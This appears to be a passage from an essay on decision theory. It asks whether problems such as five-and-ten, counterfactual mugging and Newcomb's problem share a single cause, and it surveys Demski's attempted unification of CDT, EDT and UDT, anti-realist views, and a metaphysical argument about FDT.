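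This is evidence against unity, but it isn't conclusive, because a partial solution may depend on a special feature of its problem. Exploration, for instance, works on the five-and-ten problem only if the agent can face it many times. A better test is to imagine a complete solution to one problem and ask what else it would solve.

With a perfect theory of logical counterfactuals, the five-and-ten agent would know what the $10 was worth, the Troll Bridge agent could work out whether the bridge would hold, and an FDT agent could draw the missing arrows in her graph. These three problems therefore reduce to the lack of such a theory. With the theory, you would also know that the mugger would have given you $10,000 if the digit of pi had been even, but you would still have to decide whether that matters now that you know it is odd. Two drivers in a game of Chicken could still crash, even if both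 knew exactly what would follow from swerving and from going straight.

Suppose instead that someone proved that a rational agent should always pay the mugger. You would know to follow the policy that looked best beforehand, but you could still be unable to fit an accurate model of the world inside your head. You also wouldn't know from the proof which of several bargains to insist on, or what a program would get if it returned a different output from the one it does return.

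There seem to be at least four problems: how to value acts you won't perform, how to model a world larger than you, how much of your evidence to set aside, and how agents with different aims settle on one outcome. Some cases combine them. The mugger who uses a digit of pi raises the first and third together, and a commitment race begins when agents set evidence aside to get a better bargain.

### An attempt at unification

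Demski once thought he could separate questions about counterfactuals from those about updatelessness. He used a simple account of counterfactuals, on which CDT and EDT agree, and attributed the remaining hard problems to the difficulty of being updateless. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), he gave up this division and tried to unify CDT, EDT and UDT.

Demski changed his mind because of the transparent Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. If you see the million, you are certain to take only that box, because otherwise it would be empty. Taking both boxes then has probability zero, even if you intended to experiment now and then, so you have no probabilities for what would follow conditional on taking both. His arguments that CDT and EDT agree had all assumed that every act has positive probability.

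He found it natural to let the agent wonder whether she is in the predictor's simulation. A full box then no longer guarantees that the million is real or that she will take only one box. This lets her update on what she sees and still doubt it, which could allow her to act like a UDT agent. It also connects the problem to self-locating belief. Jessica Taylor had shown that a CDT agent who reasons as a thirder can follow UDT's policies, and Caspar Oesterheld had noted a similar result for an EDT agent who reasons as a halfer. This suggested the equation

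CDT + thirding = EDT + halfing = UDT

Wei Dai pointed out that the equation is false because the theories differ in how well they coordinate an agent's choices. UDT does best, followed by EDT with halfing and then CDT with thirding. CDT falls behind in another version of the absent-minded driver's problem, where leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2. The driver should keep going. But if he uses CDT and expects to take every exit, he knows he is at the first one and expects that if he continued, he would leave at the second and get 0. So he exits and gets 1. An EDT agent can treat his choice as settling what he does at both exits, in which case he continues.

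*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects to choosing a theory of self-locating belief for how well it works with a decision theory. How confident you should be that you are at the first exit seems to depend on your evidence, and it would be strange if it also depended on whether you followed CDT or EDT. The objection doesn't affect the mathematical results, but it makes them less persuasive as an account of what a rational person believes.

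Demski also hoped that agents could learn to act like this. Ordinary exploration isn't enough, because if a perfect predictor runs the game, an agent never sees a full box and then takes both. Its beliefs about what would happen if it did can be completely wrong, and no experience will correct them. But he noticed that the agent could run its own program to find out what it would do if it saw a full box. On the rounds where the answer was "take both", it could observe that the box was empty, which would give it evidence about an act it never performs.

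He couldn't turn this idea into a working algorithm. He later added a note saying that he no longer endorses the post's approach, though he stands by most of its specific observations. Logical updatelessness also remained unsolved. Demski came to suspect that looking for a fixed prior over logical facts is the wrong approach and that the question is how an agent could *learn* to be updateless.

### Is there anything to settle?

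Perhaps the theories never disagreed and so don't need to be unified. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, says that one-boxers and two-boxers have different conceptions of rationality. One-boxers think they are choosing between a million and a thousand, while two-boxers think they can choose only whether to take the thousand, not whether to have the million. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* similarly assigns updatelessness to a separate theory of commitment, though this would still leave EDT and CDT as rivals.

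We can also separate the theories by what they take an agent to be. If you are an algorithm, your twin in the next room is also you, so you cooperate with her. Winning more money is then a weak argument for the theory, because someone could invent a "genetic decision theory" on which you are your genes, and identical twins who followed it would also cooperate. The genetic theory has a problem when twins reason differently, because one may cooperate while the other defects. Checking whether the two parties choose alike therefore tests at least part of a claim about what an agent is.

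*Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and argues that there is no fact about which theory is best. It compares the dispute to one about the best programming language rather than one about the structure of benzene. The post lists eight ways to make precise the idea that the better theory leads to better outcomes, and they favour different theories. If a miracle overrode your programming at the moment of choice, the prediction could be wrong, so you would do better to follow CDT and take both boxes. If you compare people who actually take one box with people who take both, EDT does better. You could also compare people who *adopt* each theory, or programmers who build it into their machines. Which theory does better then depends on whether the predictors they meet reward or punish that choice.

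The post uses "Floating Decision Theory" to illustrate the danger of treating anything at all as a choice. This theory is like CDT, except that it recommends floating gently to the ground if you fall off the Empire State Building. You would be better off floating, but that doesn't make the theory better than CDT. The post argues that someone whose choice is perfectly predictable can't take a different number of boxes either, so it isn't obvious what it means to say that she should. A commenter replied that floating would be the right choice for anyone who had the option, and that a theory isn't at fault if the option never comes up.

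Another commenter compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. Metalworkers, cooks and alchemists each had useful ways of thinking about materials, and it might have seemed that none was best until chemistry turned out to be far more accurate and useful than any of them. The commenter thinks ideas such as reflective oracles and logical inductors suggest that decision theory could make similar progress. A reader responded that chemists wanted to make useful materials, while people who argue about decision theory often seem to want the truth about rationality and haven't said what would count as getting it right.

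The anti-realist has a good case that there is no fact about how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, since even Neal's participant and Sjölander's policymaker are asking different questions. The case is much weaker for the five-and-ten problem, because the $10 bill is certainly worth more. An agent gets more by taking it whether it does so because of a miracle, its program, or its programmer's design.

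### The argument from metaphysics

In July 2026, Schmied argued in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* that the real disagreement is about what exists. He imagines an artificial agent that someone creates and immediately blackmails, before it has had a chance to commit itself to anything. As in Schwarz's blackmail case, FDT recommends refusing, and Schmied considers three ways to make sense of this:

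- There are other branches of reality, and by refusing, the agent affects whether it faces blackmail there.
- By refusing, the agent changes the past or makes its present situation impossible.
- The agent may be an abstract computation, which determines whether the blackmail happens in the physical world.

He thinks that something like these claims is true, but that most people don't accept them and FDT's supporters should defend them openly. The supporters usually argue instead about the word "rational" or how much money FDT agents make.

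Several commenters denied that FDT needs any of this. One suggested that a person with ordinary beliefs about reality could hold that an act is good if it belongs to the strategy with the best results. Another pointed out that people use probabilities without believing that every possible outcome happens somewhere, and that even a CDT agent imagines acts it won't perform. Schmied replied that an ordinary agent imagines acts it could still perform, whereas an FDT agent imagines making its own situation impossible. He also asked in what sense refusing is the best strategy for an agent already facing blackmail, since refusing will leave that agent worse off.

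The answer to this question doesn't have to be about what exists, because the agent might care about how things would have gone in situations it knows aren't real. Schmied rejects this possibility because he doubts that anyone would care about something they didn't on some level believe was real. Some people identify with their algorithm for a simpler reason, which is that doing so gives intuitive answers to particular decision problems. When DiGiovanni asked in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* whether this was the motivation, someone replied that it was and that the intuitions were very convincing.

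Dai agreed that the presentation of FDT had played down its metaphysics. His own first post on UDT had been explicit about it, describing the decision maker as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. But he added that metaphysics doesn't help much with logical updatelessness. If every possible world exists, you have a reason to keep caring about the world where the mugger's coin landed heads, but it seems to make no sense to say there is also a world where an odd digit of pi is even.

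Schmied suggested that you could instead imagine that you are wrong about the digit. You might be in the mugger's prediction, wrongly believing that the digit is odd, while in the real world it is even. A commenter objected that this requires the agent to think incorrectly, and that nobody yet knows how to tell when two programs are similar enough for one's choice to count as the other's.

So a metaphysical argument might persuade someone to pay in counterfactual mugging, but it wouldn't give the agent in the five-and-ten problem a value for taking the larger bill. Two drivers could also agree about everything that exists and still disagree about who should swerve.

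### Doing without the predictor

Most of these questions also arise outside Newcomb's problem, in cases that have no predictor. The five-and-ten problem and Elga's bet on the laws of nature both raise the problem of valuing acts you won't perform. The case of two AIXIs raises the problem of modelling the world, and the absent-minded driver shows how a plan can conflict with a later choice.

The predictor is more useful for showing why someone might ignore evidence or treat another event as depending on their choice. But the predictor isn't essential even for this, because Alice's card game and the twins' dilemma raise the same questions.
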